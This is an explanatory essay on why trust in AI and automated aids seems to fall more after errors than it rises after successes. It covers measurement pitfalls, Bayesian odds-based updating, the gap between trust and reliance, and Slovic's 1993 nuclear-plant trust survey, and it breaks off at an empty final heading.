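# Trust in AI after errors and after successes: the negativity asymmetry

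## What is compared when an error is said to outweigh a success

People revise their trust in an automated aid, such as a chatbot or a pharmacy's pill-checking system, as they watch it succeed and fail. A common claim, in everyday talk and in research on automation, is that trust builds slowly and one bad mistake undoes it. On this view, trust in machines shows negativity bias, the general tendency to give bad information more weight than equally strong good information. The claim matters in practice because people lose the help of a good aid if they abandon it after one error, and they go on following a bad one if they ignore its errors.

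Suppose someone rates their trust in an aid at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. The rating rises to 72 if the aid then answers correctly and falls to 60 if it answers wrongly. The asymmetry ratio, meaning the fall after one error divided by the rise after one success, is 10 divided by 2, or 5. Any ratio above 1 counts as an error-success asymmetry.

In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 licensed US pharmacists checked filled prescriptions with an image-recognition system that was right about 79% of the time. They rated their trust in the system after each case. On average, their ratings changed by 2.98 points after a correct output and by 15.80 points after a wrong one, a ratio of about 5.3.

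### Three different comparisons

A ratio of 5 compares the effect of a source's errors on trust with the effect of the same source's successes. The ratio alone doesn't establish that people are harder on machines than on other people, or that they are wrong to react as they do, because each of those claims requires a separate comparison.

To show that people are harder on machines than on other people, an experiment needs a person who makes the same error as the machine. Researchers can then measure the machine-human gap, which is the fall in trust after the machine's error minus the fall after the person's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) summarises earlier research as showing that people lose confidence in AI systems faster than in human forecasters after seeing both make the same mistakes. Researchers treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, a preference for a human over an algorithm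 that performs better. In the original account, this preference appears after people have seen the algorithm err.

The gap and the ratio can vary independently. If trust in both the machine and a human adviser rises by 2 points after a success and falls by 10 after an error, the ratio is 5 for each and the gap between them is zero. People would then be equally unforgiving of both. If instead trust in the machine rises by 10 after a success and falls by 10 after an error, while trust in the person falls by only 4 after an error, the gap is 6 points, even though an error lowers trust in the machine by only as much as a success raises it.

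Whether a stronger reaction to errors is a mistake depends on how far trust should have moved. Someone who updates correctly also reacts more to the failures of a source that usually succeeds, and the ratio of their reaction to a failure to their reaction to a success equals the odds of success they expected. A ratio of 5 is therefore right for someone who expected five correct answers for every wrong one, but it is a large overreaction for someone who expected the aid to be right half the time and so should have reacted equally to both.

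This makes some familiar findings harder to interpret than they look. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, mentions cases in which trust dropped significantly after errors although the system was still performing within expected bounds. Whether such a drop is an overreaction depends on its size, because someone who updates correctly also lowers their trust after an expected sort of error and raises it again over the successes that follow.

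People make a different kind of mistake when they turn away from an algorithm that does better than they do. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites experiments in which people relied less on algorithmic advice after seeing it err, even though it outperformed human judgment. This choice reduces accuracy, however people revised their beliefs about the algorithm. They might have revised those beliefs correctly and still chosen badly because they overestimated their own ability.

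### Trust and reliance

Trust here means a person's belief or stated attitude that a source will perform well. Reliance means using the source, whether by following its output, choosing it or paying for it. In the usual theory, performance shapes trust, trust guides reliance, and further use provides new evidence about performance, which shapes trust again. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) adopts this theory for automated driving.

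Trust ratings and reliance can change differently because reliance also depends on the alternatives. Suppose a person rates their trust in an aid at 90 and in their own judgment at 60. An error that lowers trust in the aid to 70 is a large drop, but the person still trusts the aid more than their own judgment and need not change their behaviour. If trust in the aid had started at 62, a fall of 4 points would have been enough to reverse the decision. Effort and stakes also affect reliance.

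Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, found such a split between trust and reliance among 131 people who classified images with simulated AI advice that got worse for a stretch and then recovered. Participants' performance with the advice, on a standard measure of how well people tell two categories apart, fell from about 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 during the bad stretch and then returned to about 2.0. Their reports of how much they used the advice also returned to the initial level, but their rated trust fell during the bad stretch and did not recover. The evidence on reliance is partly indirect, since it rests on performance and self-report, and a single question measured trust. Still, whether the bad stretch appears to have done lasting damage depends on whether one looks at the ratings or at performance.

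Low trust can also go with high reliance. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and told them the right answer each time. Participants rated the chatbot's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but on the fifth question it still persuaded 61% of them to accept its answer. People had been unsure about these questions to begin with, so their own judgment was a weak alternative.

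Trust and reliance sometimes change together. In a driving simulator study by Ebinger and colleagues, drivers' trust dropped at once when the automated car swerved strongly into the next lane, and they watched the road more. Trust and reliance both recovered once the car drove reliably again, although trust took longer to recover than to fall.

An experiment that records only behaviour cannot show why people fail to adjust. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three cases after feedback: people's reported beliefs stay the same, their beliefs change in the right direction but too little, or their beliefs change but their reliance does not.

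### How researchers measure the change

The most direct method is to ask for a trust rating after every trial. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, gave 75 people 40 picture-recognition trials with an automated aid and defined the adjustment on trial *i* as

Trust adjustment(*i*) = Trust(*i*) − Trust(*i* − 1).

Forty ratings give 39 changes in trust per person, each tied to one success or one failure. Failures had the larger effect. This method isolates the effect of single events better than a questionnaire at the end of a session, but it measures only the trust people report.

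Where the task is to estimate a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 40, is advised 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1.

Other experiments have people choose between forecasters, for instance between an algorithm's predictions and their own. This choice is close to what matters in practice, but it is a coarse measure of trust. It changes only when trust in one forecaster drops below trust in the other, so it doesn't show how much trust has changed.

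Bets give a finer scale and attach money to the participant's answer. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants judged whether an AI system's answer was right and staked between 0 and 10 cents on that judgment. The study used stakes rather than self-reports because of earlier evidence that people's reports differ from their actions. A large stake does not necessarily indicate trust, since the participant may be betting that the system is wrong.

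For advisers that argue their case, Jones and colleagues used a persuasion rate, the share of conversations after which a person holds the adviser's answer, counting only those in which the adviser had argued against the person's first answer. This rate needs a baseline because unsure people sometimes switch without being persuaded. With two possible answers and a confidence of *c* between 0 and 1, they estimated the chance of such a switch as (1 − *c*)/2. A person who is 20% confident would therefore switch 40% of the time without persuasion, and the 61% for the discredited chatbot should be compared with a baseline of about 40%.

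### What a fair test needs

Comparing one error with one success is a fair test only if the two are similar in size. Yang and colleagues found that a correct recommendation raised trust more when the person had got the answer wrong alone, and that a wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the final answer was also wrong. A test that compared easy successes with serious failures would therefore show an asymmetry created by its materials. The change in trust also depends on how surprising the outcome is. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that general trust in an overconfident AI moved more after errors, while trust in an underconfident one moved more after successes.

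People must also be able to tell that an error has occurred. When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, the chatbot persuaded about nine in ten people on the fifth question, whether it had been right or wrong on all four earlier ones. This result is weak evidence of how people weigh errors, because many participants may not have known there were any. The timing of ratings matters for the same reason. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants rated incorrect recommendations lower than correct ones, but they had not yet received any feedback on them. Their ratings therefore reflect how plausible the advice looked, not how they reacted to a known mistake.

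Differences between people can look like reactions to errors. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined what happened after an AI made a mistake that seemed obvious to the participant. People revised their beliefs on the next task in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But these mistakes were concentrated among people who rarely revised their beliefs at all. With controls for the individual, the round and the recommendation, the difference shrank from about 11 percentage points to 0.7, too small to distinguish from chance.

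The ratio of the trust lost after an error to the trust gained after a success also depends on the starting level. On a 100-point scale, an unbiased person might move up 10 points after a success and down 10 after an error. At 50 the ratio is 1. At 95 a success can add only 5 points while an error still removes 10, so the ratio is 2 even though the person is still unbiased. The starting level matters far more for a second unbiased person, who moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 100 after a success or towards 0 after an error. At 95 that person would gain 0.5 points or lose 9.5, a ratio of 19.

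| Starting trust | 10 points either way, up to the limit of 100 | A tenth of the distance to the end of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +10 / −10, ratio 1 | +5 / −5, ratio 1 |
| 70 | +10 / −10, ratio 1 | +3 / −7, ratio 2.3 |
| 95 | +5 / −10, ratio 2 | +0.5 / −9.5, ratio 19 |

The asymmetry in the middle column comes entirely from a flaw in the measuring instrument. The asymmetry in the right-hand column may be partly justified, because someone who updates correctly behaves in much the same way. Both can occur without any tendency to give bad news extra weight.

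A group average in the middle of the scale does not rule out the problem. If six people in ten rate their trust at 100 and four rate it at 50, the average is 80. A success that adds 10 points for anyone with room to rise raises the average by only 4, because the six people at 100 cannot go higher. An error that takes 10 points from everyone lowers the average by 10, so its measured effect is 2.5 times as large.

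A fair comparison also requires both changes to start from the same level of trust, as they did in the opening example. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a robot delivered material successfully, then fell to 57.0 after it failed. The fall of 19.5 points was 1.7 times the rise of 11.2, but it started from a higher level, and the robot had displayed a happy face with its success.

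One remedy is to express each fall as a percentage of the rating just before it. Ebinger and colleagues did this when they compared failures early and late in a drive, because trust had grown between them and so had further to fall. Early failures lowered trust by 31% and late ones by 35%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This method helps when comparing one fall with another, but not when a success comes at a rating of 95, because the rating can still rise by only 5 points.

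Long runs of ratings bring in a related piece of arithmetic. Suppose an aid is right 80 times and wrong 20 times, and trust ends the session where it began. The rises and falls must then add up to the same total, so the average fall has to be four times the average rise, whatever is going on in the person's head. For an aid that is right 79% of the time, like the pharmacists' system, the figure would be about 3.8. The observed 5.3 is still higher, but the distance to explain is much shorter than the distance from 1. (The match is rough, since Kim and colleagues averaged the sizes of the changes without regard to direction.)

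Measures of reliance also have ceilings. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, chatbots persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with them in the first conversation, before they had any record to be judged on. After four correct answers, the figure was 90%. From 83%, it could rise by at most 17 points but fall by as many as 83. Human advisers in the same experiment began at 50% and stood at 51% after four correct answers, so a ceiling cannot explain why a good record added so little for them.

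## How far trust should fall after one failure

If someone updates their trust correctly, the fall after a failure divided by the rise after a success equals the odds of success they expected. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

The derivation rests on the martingale property, under which a Bayesian's expected change in belief is zero. As Denrell (2024) explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, if people could anticipate that the next piece of evidence would raise their estimate on average, they should have raised it already. The property concerns only the average change, so the direction of the next change can still be predictable. Someone who expects an aid to succeed nine times in ten can predict that their trust will probably rise slightly, but the chance of a large fall balances these small, likely gains. *Martingale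 Score* (2025), which uses the property to test the reasoning of language models, therefore overstates it by describing the direction of the next change as unpredictable from the present belief.

Let *p* be the chance of success that the person expects on the next trial. Their estimate of the source's reliability rises by *R* after a success and falls by *F* after a failure. For the average change to be zero,

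*p* × *R* − (1 − *p*) × *F* = 0, and therefore *F* / *R* = *p* / (1 − *p*).

The right-hand side is the expected odds of success. The ratio is 1 at *p* = 0.5 and 9 at *p* = 0.9. At *p* = 0.2 it is 0.25, so a success should move the estimate four times as far as a failure.

An election example from Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, shows that correct updating can be very lopsided. A politician wins if they reach polling day without a gaffe and loses otherwise. Suppose the campaign lasts 100 days and has an even chance of passing without one. The first quiet day raises an observer's belief in victory by about 0.35 points, whereas a gaffe on that day would lower it by 50. The fall is about 144 times the rise, which matches the odds of about 144 to 1 against a gaffe on any given day. A chart of these beliefs would look like trust that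 builds slowly and collapses at once, even though the observer updates without bias.

The *p* in this rule is the person's own expectation, which may differ from the source's record. The pharmacists who checked prescriptions had a ratio of about 5.3, which is what the rule gives for someone who expects 84% of outputs to be correct. The system was actually correct 79% of the time, so slight optimism could explain their ratio as well as a bias against errors could.

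### A tested aid and a new one

The odds rule determines the ratio but not how far trust falls. Suppose a person expects each of two aids to be right about 97% of the time.

A Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), is a standard way to describe beliefs about an aid's reliability, and *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) also starts from it. Here α and β work like counts of past successes and failures, and the expected reliability is α/(α + β). Bayes' rule adds 1 to α after a success and 1 to β after a failure. If the tested aid's long record is represented by Beta(97, 3), one failure lowers the estimate from 97% to 97/101, or about 96%.

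A person starts using a new aid that has no record and may have been installed incorrectly. They think there is a 95% chance that it is sound and right 99% of the time, and a 5% chance that it is faulty and right only 60% of the time. Before the aid makes its first mistake, the probability that it is sound and will err on a given answer is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, and the probability that it is faulty and will err is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. After the mistake, the probability that the aid is sound falls to 0.0095/0.0295, or about 32%, and its expected reliability is about 73%.

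| | Tested aid | New aid |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reliability at the start | 97.0% | 97.05% |
| After one success | 97.03% | 97.8% |
| After one failure | 96.0% | 72.6% |
| Fall divided by rise | 32 | 33 |
| Successes in a row needed to undo the failure | 33 | 8 |

Someone who is right 80% of the time alone should keep the tested aid and drop the new one, although the two had almost the same expected reliability and have almost the same ratio. A mistake by the new aid is more informative because it is a sign that the whole system may be broken, while a mistake by the tested aid only adds one entry to a long record. The psychologist Paul Slovic similarly remarked that people learn more from an accident than from a safe day.

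The last row of the table shows that the larger fall is quicker to undo. The person is now unsure whether the new aid is sound, so each further success shifts their estimate more. If they can watch its answers without acting on them, two correct ones in a row bring the estimate back to 82%, and they should start using it again.

A person can therefore have the right ratio and still revise their beliefs by far too little or far too much. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compared people's revisions of their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy with the revisions Bayes' rule would give. Across 3,430 updates, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. That estimate pools rises and falls. If people halved both, their ratio would still equal the odds, and a test based on the ratio would not detect the error.

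### What a bias against errors would look like

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, adapted the Beta model so that failures and successes can carry different weights. A success adds *w*ₛ to α and a failure adds *w*𝒻 to β. Dividing the resulting fall by the resulting rise gives

fall / rise = (α / β) × [*w*𝒻 (α + β + *w*ₛ)] / [*w*ₛ (α + β + *w*𝒻)].

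The term α/β is the expected odds of success. The rest of the formula equals 1 when the two weights are equal, so the odds rule then holds even if the weights are not 1. Doubling both weights, for example, has the same effect as halving α and β, so it describes a Bayesian who began with a less firm opinion. Only unequal weights depart from Bayes, and a bias against errors means giving failures more weight than successes. If someone using the tested aid gives failures three times the weight of successes, one mistake lowers their estimate to 94.2% instead of 96.0%, and the ratio rises from 32 to about 95.

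Finding out whether someone's failure weight is higher than their success weight requires fitting both weights to their ratings. Guo and Yang did this and generally found that the failure weight was larger.

Unequal weights also do lasting damage, because in this model further experience does not correct them. If the source is right a share *r* of the time, trust settles at

*r* *w*ₛ / [*r* *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*𝒻].

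Guo and Yang illustrate their model with a success weight of 20 and a failure weight of 50. With those weights, trust in an aid that is right 90% of the time settles at about 78%. Someone who is right 80% of the time without the aid would end up permanently rejecting it, even though it is more accurate than they are.

This person is clearly biased, but an analyst who applied the odds rule carelessly would miss it. Once the person's trust has settled, their average fall must be nine times their average rise, because successes are nine times as common as failures. Nine is also the aid's true odds of success, so the person would seem unbiased if the analyst used those odds as the benchmark. The bias appears only when the analyst uses the person's own expectation of 78%, for which the right ratio is 3.6. Once trust has levelled off, experiments that report people's reactions and the system's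 accuracy, but not what people expected, can't show whether those people are biased.

A better method is to calculate the Bayesian change in trust for each trial and measure what fraction of it the person makes, separately for rises and falls. One of the models in *The Belief Update Gate* does this. Someone who makes half of every warranted change, up or down, updates too little but treats successes and errors alike. If they make half of each rise but all of each fall, they respond too strongly to errors relative to successes.

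The fractions could also be unequal in the other direction. When a source usually succeeds, a success is weak evidence about it and a failure is strong evidence. For the new aid, a success multiplies the odds that it is sound by 1.65, while a failure divides them by 40. According to *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If that holds for trust in machines, people should gain too much trust from each success of a reliable aid and lose too little after a failure. The loss would still be larger than the gain, but by a smaller ratio than the odds justify.

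All these tests assume that people take the feedback at face value. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models someone who divides their belief between the true account of how the evidence arises and some other account. Their beliefs can drift predictably, for instance towards what they already thought, even though they apply Bayes' rule correctly to the world as they see it. A participant who suspects that the experimenter's answer key is wrong may therefore look biased.

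Researchers sometimes use "rational" in a much weaker sense than this. Yang and colleagues call people rational because they raise their trust after successes and lower it after failures, which concerns only the direction of the change. Guo and Yang describe one group of participants as Bayesian decision makers because their trust responded to performance and then stabilised. Someone who weighs successes and failures unequally can fit both descriptions.

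### Costs, repeated errors and systems that change

There are good reasons to react strongly to one failure, all compatible with the odds rule. Some justify a large fall in trust, while others mean that even a small fall is enough to change what a person should do.

Costs belong to the second kind. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) treats trust as a Bayesian belief about an AI system, and reliance as a choice between the expected value of accepting its decision and the expected value of not accepting it. Suppose a correct answer saves a nurse one minute, a wrong one costs 30 minutes, and working without the aid neither saves nor costs anything. Relying on the aid pays only if

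*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 30, which means *p* > 30/31, or about 96.8%.

At 97%, the tested aid is just reliable enough to use. One failure lowers the estimate to 96.0%, and the nurse should stop using the aid until it has given 24 correct answers in a row. A one-point drop in trust therefore takes reliance from full to none. Rare but serious failures can justify such an abrupt change, but they don't justify lowering the estimate of how often the aid is right any further, unless the severity of the harm is a sign that something is broken.

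Errors that repeat on similar inputs can justify a larger fall in trust, but over a narrower range of inputs. If a program always gives the same answer to the same question and is wrong on 3% of questions, a user should expect a 97% chance of a correct answer to a question they haven't tried. If the answer is wrong, the chance of a correct answer to that question drops to zero, but trust in the program on unrelated questions should hardly change.

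After a failure, it is hard to judge which other questions count as similar. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from what a language model gets right or wrong, across 79 tasks. People generalised in consistent ways, but their expectations did not always match the models' actual strengths. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. A person may therefore lower their trust by a sensible amount, but on the wrong questions.

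An error also reveals more when the task is easy. Suppose that on easy questions a sound aid is right 99.9% of the time and a faulty one 60%. A mistake then lowers the probability that the new aid is sound from 95% to about 5%. If the figures on hard questions are 70% and 50%, a mistake lowers it only to 92%. People seem to have some grasp of this. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a model less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy. Its preregistered hypothesis was that errors on easy tasks would also reduce use of the AI more, because they are more surprising.

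Another reason for trust to fall sharply after one failure is that the system may change, which makes its old successes a poor guide to how it performs now. Pulcu and Browning (2017), in *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, compare two colleagues. One compliments your work 80% of the times you meet, year after year, so a single compliment or its absence means little. The other goes through phases of approval and disapproval, so today's reaction is a good clue to tomorrow's.

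The same applies to software after an update. Suppose a user has a record equivalent to Beta(970, 30) and, after an update, gives the old evidence a hundredth of its former weight. The expected reliability is still 97%, but the belief is now Beta(9.7, 0.3). One failure lowers the estimate to about 88%, whereas before the update it would have lowered it by a tenth of a percentage point. A success also raises the estimate by more than before, and a failure still moves it about 32 times as far as a success does.

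### Choices that caution does not justify

None of these reasons supports choosing a source one knows to be worse. The person who is right 80% of the time alone and believes, after a failure, that the tested aid is right 96% of the time should expect to make five times as many errors by working alone. This choice is worse when errors do more harm, provided that the person's own errors do as much harm as the aid's. Repeated errors on one kind of question may be a reason to avoid the aid for those questions, but only if the person expects to do better alone. The 96% should already account for any chance that the aid has changed.

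It is often hard to show that people knew which source was worse. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, describe an experiment in which people searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier. They preferred their own judgment to that of a more accurate decision aid, but they may not have noticed that the aid was better.

People may also care about their reputations, besides accuracy. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a firm that watches how a worker forecasts with the help of an algorithm. A worker who never overrides the algorithm gives the firm little reason to keep them, so workers override it even when their own information is less accurate. Their forecasts are worse than they need to be, even though the workers are perfectly rational Bayesians. This could well explain some behaviour in workplaces, but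 it is a less natural explanation for behaviour in an anonymous online experiment that pays people for correct answers.

Dropping a source can also cut off evidence about it. Denrell calls the result the hot stove effect. People who underrate a source stop trying it and never find out that they were wrong, while people who overrate it keep using it and correct their mistake. The effect can occur even if people only sample a disappointing source less often. In Denrell's example, learners draw two payoffs from a source whose true average is zero, then ten more if the first two look good but only one more if they look bad. Each learner then takes a plain average of all the payoffs they have seen, and about 59% end up with an estimate that is too low.

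Bayesian learners avoid the error on average, but not individually. Denrell proves that, when payoffs and priors are normally distributed, most learners' final estimates fall below the true average of the sources they might have met, while a minority's are far enough above it to offset them. Most users in a survey could therefore underrate an aid even if every one of them had updated correctly.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* reaches a related conclusion about high-stakes supervision. A doctor who follows or overrules a machine's advice on biopsies learns whether the machine was right only if the biopsy goes ahead. In the model, such a supervisor may hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely, or may wrongly come to believe that the machine is better than they are. The remedy in both cases is to keep checking the source's answers, even when not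 acting on them, where checking is practical.

### Trust ratings are not probabilities

The odds rule applies to probabilities and expected values. Most experiments record trust ratings instead, and a rating of 80 out of 100 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of success.

The ratio of the drop in trust after a failure to the gain after a success depends on the scale. For the new aid, a success raises the probability that it is sound from 95% to 96.9%, and a failure lowers it to 32%, a ratio of 33. If the person's feeling of trust instead follows the logarithm of the odds, a success raises it by 0.50 and a failure lowers it by 3.69, a ratio of about 7, even though the beliefs are the same. An experimenter who treated the logarithmic ratings as probabilities would wrongly conclude that a person who updated perfectly by Bayes' rule was far too forgiving.

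Augenblick and Rabin describe someone whose estimate of an unknown quantity swings from 0.01 to 0.99 and back many times. A Bayesian would very rarely behave like this if the quantity can only be 0 or 1, but the same swings may be ordinary if it can lie anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. Without some way to judge the scale, nobody can tell whether the swings are too large.

Small changes in trust may also not show up in the rating. *The Belief Update Gate* includes a model in which people report a change only when the warranted change is large enough. Such a person would report the one-point fall after the tested aid's failure but not the 0.03-point rise after a success. A whole-number scale has much the same effect. The measured ratio of fall to rise would be infinite for that trial, even though the person's belief followed Bayes' rule exactly.

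Numerical advice raises a different problem, since an estimate is seldom simply right or wrong. What matters is the typical size of each party's errors. If the person's and the adviser's errors are independent and neither leans high or low, the best weight of advice is

own error variance / (own error variance + adviser's error variance),

where the variance is the average squared error. Two equally good judges should meet in the middle, at 0.5. If the adviser's errors are typically half as large as the person's, the weight should be 0.8. One bad estimate should lower the weight only as far as it changes the person's view of the adviser's typical error, and the odds rule gives no figure for that.

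Love and colleagues report that people's average weight of advice is usually about 0.3. Under these assumptions, that weight is right only if the adviser's error variance is more than twice the person's own. In their own experiment, 89 people estimated the mix of blue and orange in a display, saw a machine's recommendation and answered again. A simple average of the two estimates best described most people's second answers. Averaging is sensible when the person and the machine are equally accurate, but it works poorly when one is much more accurate than the other.

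### The dispute among learning theorists

Psychologists who study learning from rewards usually describe it with a learning rate, the fraction of the gap between expectation and outcome that a person closes after each trial. If someone expects success with probability *p* and has a learning rate of *a*, a success raises the estimate by *a*(1 − *p*) and a failure lowers it by *ap*. The ratio of the fall to the rise is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is the odds rule. So a Bayesian has the same learning rate for both outcomes at any given moment, about 0.25 for the new aid. A higher learning rate for failures is an asymmetry beyond the one that the odds justify.

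Some theorists have argued that the extra asymmetry is useful. Gershman (2015), in *Do learning rates adapt to the distribution of rewards?*, tested a proposal that people choosing among options should learn faster from disappointments when rewards are common, and faster from pleasant surprises when rewards are rare. In the experiments, people mostly learned faster from disappointments however common rewards were. Gershman suggests risk aversion as a possible reason. This result counts against the idea that people adjust the asymmetry to their surroundings, although the experiments involved rewards from people's own choices, not trust in an adviser.

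Pulcu and Browning offer the best experimental support for the rational reading. Thirty people chose between two shapes, one of which hid a win and one a loss. They learned faster from losses when the location of the losses kept changing and that of the wins was stable, and faster from wins when this was reversed. Li and Steyvers similarly interpret the unequal learning rates in their study of AI confidence as a preference for the most informative feedback.

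This defence may not apply as well to an ordinary aid. Wins and losses in the shapes task were independent, so people had two separate things to learn and could reasonably learn them at different speeds. When an aid is either right or wrong on each trial, people only have to learn how often it is right.

A more practical defence of overreacting to errors is based on rewards instead of accurate beliefs. In simulations for *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, a high learning rate for bad outcomes helped when the environment changed, because disappointments cluster just after a change. In a stable environment, a lower rate for bad outcomes tended to earn more. A crude habit of overreacting to errors may therefore help a person whose AI aid is often updated, but it would hurt them if the aid stayed the same.

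*Uncertainty and reward histories have distinct effects on decisions after wins* describes animals as generally learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones, and cites arguments that this helps them because unreliable signals mislead them less. Some of these asymmetries may come from the models that researchers fit. In *Learning From Success or Failure?*, people playing a card-gambling game seemed to learn more from good outcomes, but the difference vanished once the model let learning rates change over time. The model with the bias fitted 55 participants better and the one without it fitted 54 better, so the data could not decide between them.

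## News about a nuclear plant: Slovic's survey and later tests

The claim that trust is easier to lose than to gain is older than research on automated aids. Social psychologists first measured something like it in studies of how people judge one another's characters. In 1986 Myron Rothbart and Bernadette Park asked raters how many instances of behaviour it would take to confirm that a person had each of 150 personality traits, and how many to show that the person lacked it. The raters thought trustworthiness took many instances to establish and few to lose.

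Most favourable traits followed this pattern, while most unfavourable ones took few instances to confirm and many to disconfirm. *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) reports that a trait's favourability had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of instances needed to confirm it and of −0.70 with the number needed to disconfirm it. Favourability accounted for about half the variation between traits, so many traits could be exceptions. Rothbart and Park had only 10 or 11 raters for each kind of judgment, according to *Perceived changes in trait attributions to others and the self* (Sanbonmatsu, Adams and White, 2022). These raters estimated how much evidence they would need, without watching anyone behave well or badly.

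### Why a bad act can reveal more than a good one

Baumeister and colleagues treat the pattern as one case of a general negativity bias. In a hiring study they describe, interviewers who favoured a candidate switched to rejection after an average of 3.8 unfavourable pieces of information, while those who opposed a candidate needed 8.8 favourable pieces to change their minds. They prefer the evolutionary explanation that overlooking a danger even once may kill a person, whereas missing an opportunity means losing only that opportunity.

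It is hard to show that a good event and a bad event are equally large. Rozin and Royzman point out in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* that this requires a common measure, usually money. A $100 loss and a $100 win are the same size in dollars, but no similar measure exists for comparing a lie by a plant official with a well-kept set of records.

A rival explanation does not assume that people are biased. The psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston proposed that people use behaviour to sort others into categories, and that an act counts for more the better it separates one category from another, a property they called diagnosticity. Honest people hardly ever steal, but dishonest people also pass most days without stealing. One theft is therefore strong evidence of dishonesty, while a day without theft is weak evidence of honesty. The odds rule uses the same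 reasoning. Moore, Behrends and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of the Baserate Frequency of Correspondent Behavior and Trait Stereotypes*, found support for this account in a follow-up to Rothbart and Park. How common a behaviour is seems to determine how much evidence people want before they accept or reject the matching trait.

If diagnosticity is the cause, the asymmetry should reverse where good acts are rarer and more revealing than bad ones. Ability is such a case, since a poor chess player can't produce a brilliant game but a strong player sometimes blunders. Skowronski and Carlston found that dishonest acts affected people's predictions of someone's future behaviour more than honest acts did, but that intelligent acts affected them more than stupid ones. Tausch, Kenworthy and Hewstone (2007), in *The confirmability and disconfirmability of trait concepts revisited*, applied Rothbart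 and Park's approach to warmth and competence traits and found a strong negativity effect for warmth but a weak one, or none, for competence.

Trust in an automated aid is mostly a judgment of competence, so its successes can count for more than its errors, but only when a poor system could hardly have managed them. Recognising a common tablet is little evidence that a pill-checking system is competent, because a poor system could also do it. Suppose a good system solves a certain kind of hard problem half the time and a poor one solves it 5% of the time. A correct solution then multiplies the odds that the system is good by 10, while a failure only cuts them roughly in half.

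Baumeister and colleagues doubt that diagnosticity explains everything. They cite an experiment by Carolien Martijn and colleagues in which bad information weighed more heavily than good information in people's overall impressions, whether it concerned morality or ability. Skowronski and Carlston had asked for predictions, which may be why their results differed. A blunder can make someone less appealing without changing predictions of how they will do next time. Trust is closer to a prediction than to an overall impression, but a rating on a loosely worded trust scale may also reflect some of that impression.

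### The survey of 1993

Paul Slovic applied these ideas to the study of hazards. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), 103 students considered 45 hypothetical news events about a large nuclear power plant in their community, 26 good and 19 bad. For each event, they said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management and rated the strength of the effect from 1 to 7.

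Bad news had a stronger effect than good news. Half of the students (50.0%) gave an impact rating of 6 or 7 to the news that people living near the plant were less healthy than average, but only 18.3% rated the news that they were healthier than average that high. The good news with the most impact, that a local board had the authority to close the plant, got such a rating from only 38.4%. Slovic concluded from such results that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which is known as the asymmetry principle.

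Percentages of extreme ratings make the difference look larger than the averages do. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reports a reanalysis that used every response. On average, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07, a ratio of about 1.5. The difference was far too consistent to be chance, but it was much smaller than the collapse of trust people usually have in mind when they cite Slovic's survey.

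The averages also hide large differences between items. News of misconduct, such as falsified records or employees drunk on the job, was among the most damaging to trust, whereas news of a serious accident that the managers brought under control was among the least damaging. Research on character gives reason to expect a strong negativity effect for misconduct, because misconduct reflects on people's honesty.

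The survey didn't record how likely the students thought each event was, so it can't directly show whether they updated their trust correctly. The health items allow a rough check, because people living near a harmless plant should be healthier than average about as often as they are less healthy. Suppose a resident is 90% sure that the plant is harmless, and thinks that a harmful plant would have less healthy neighbours nine times in ten. News of worse health should lower the 90% to about 83%, and news of better health should raise it to about 98%. These changes are nearly equal in size, but the students reacted far more strongly to worse health. They seem to have overweighted the bad news, unless worse health also made them suspect that the managers had hidden something.

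### Slovic's explanations

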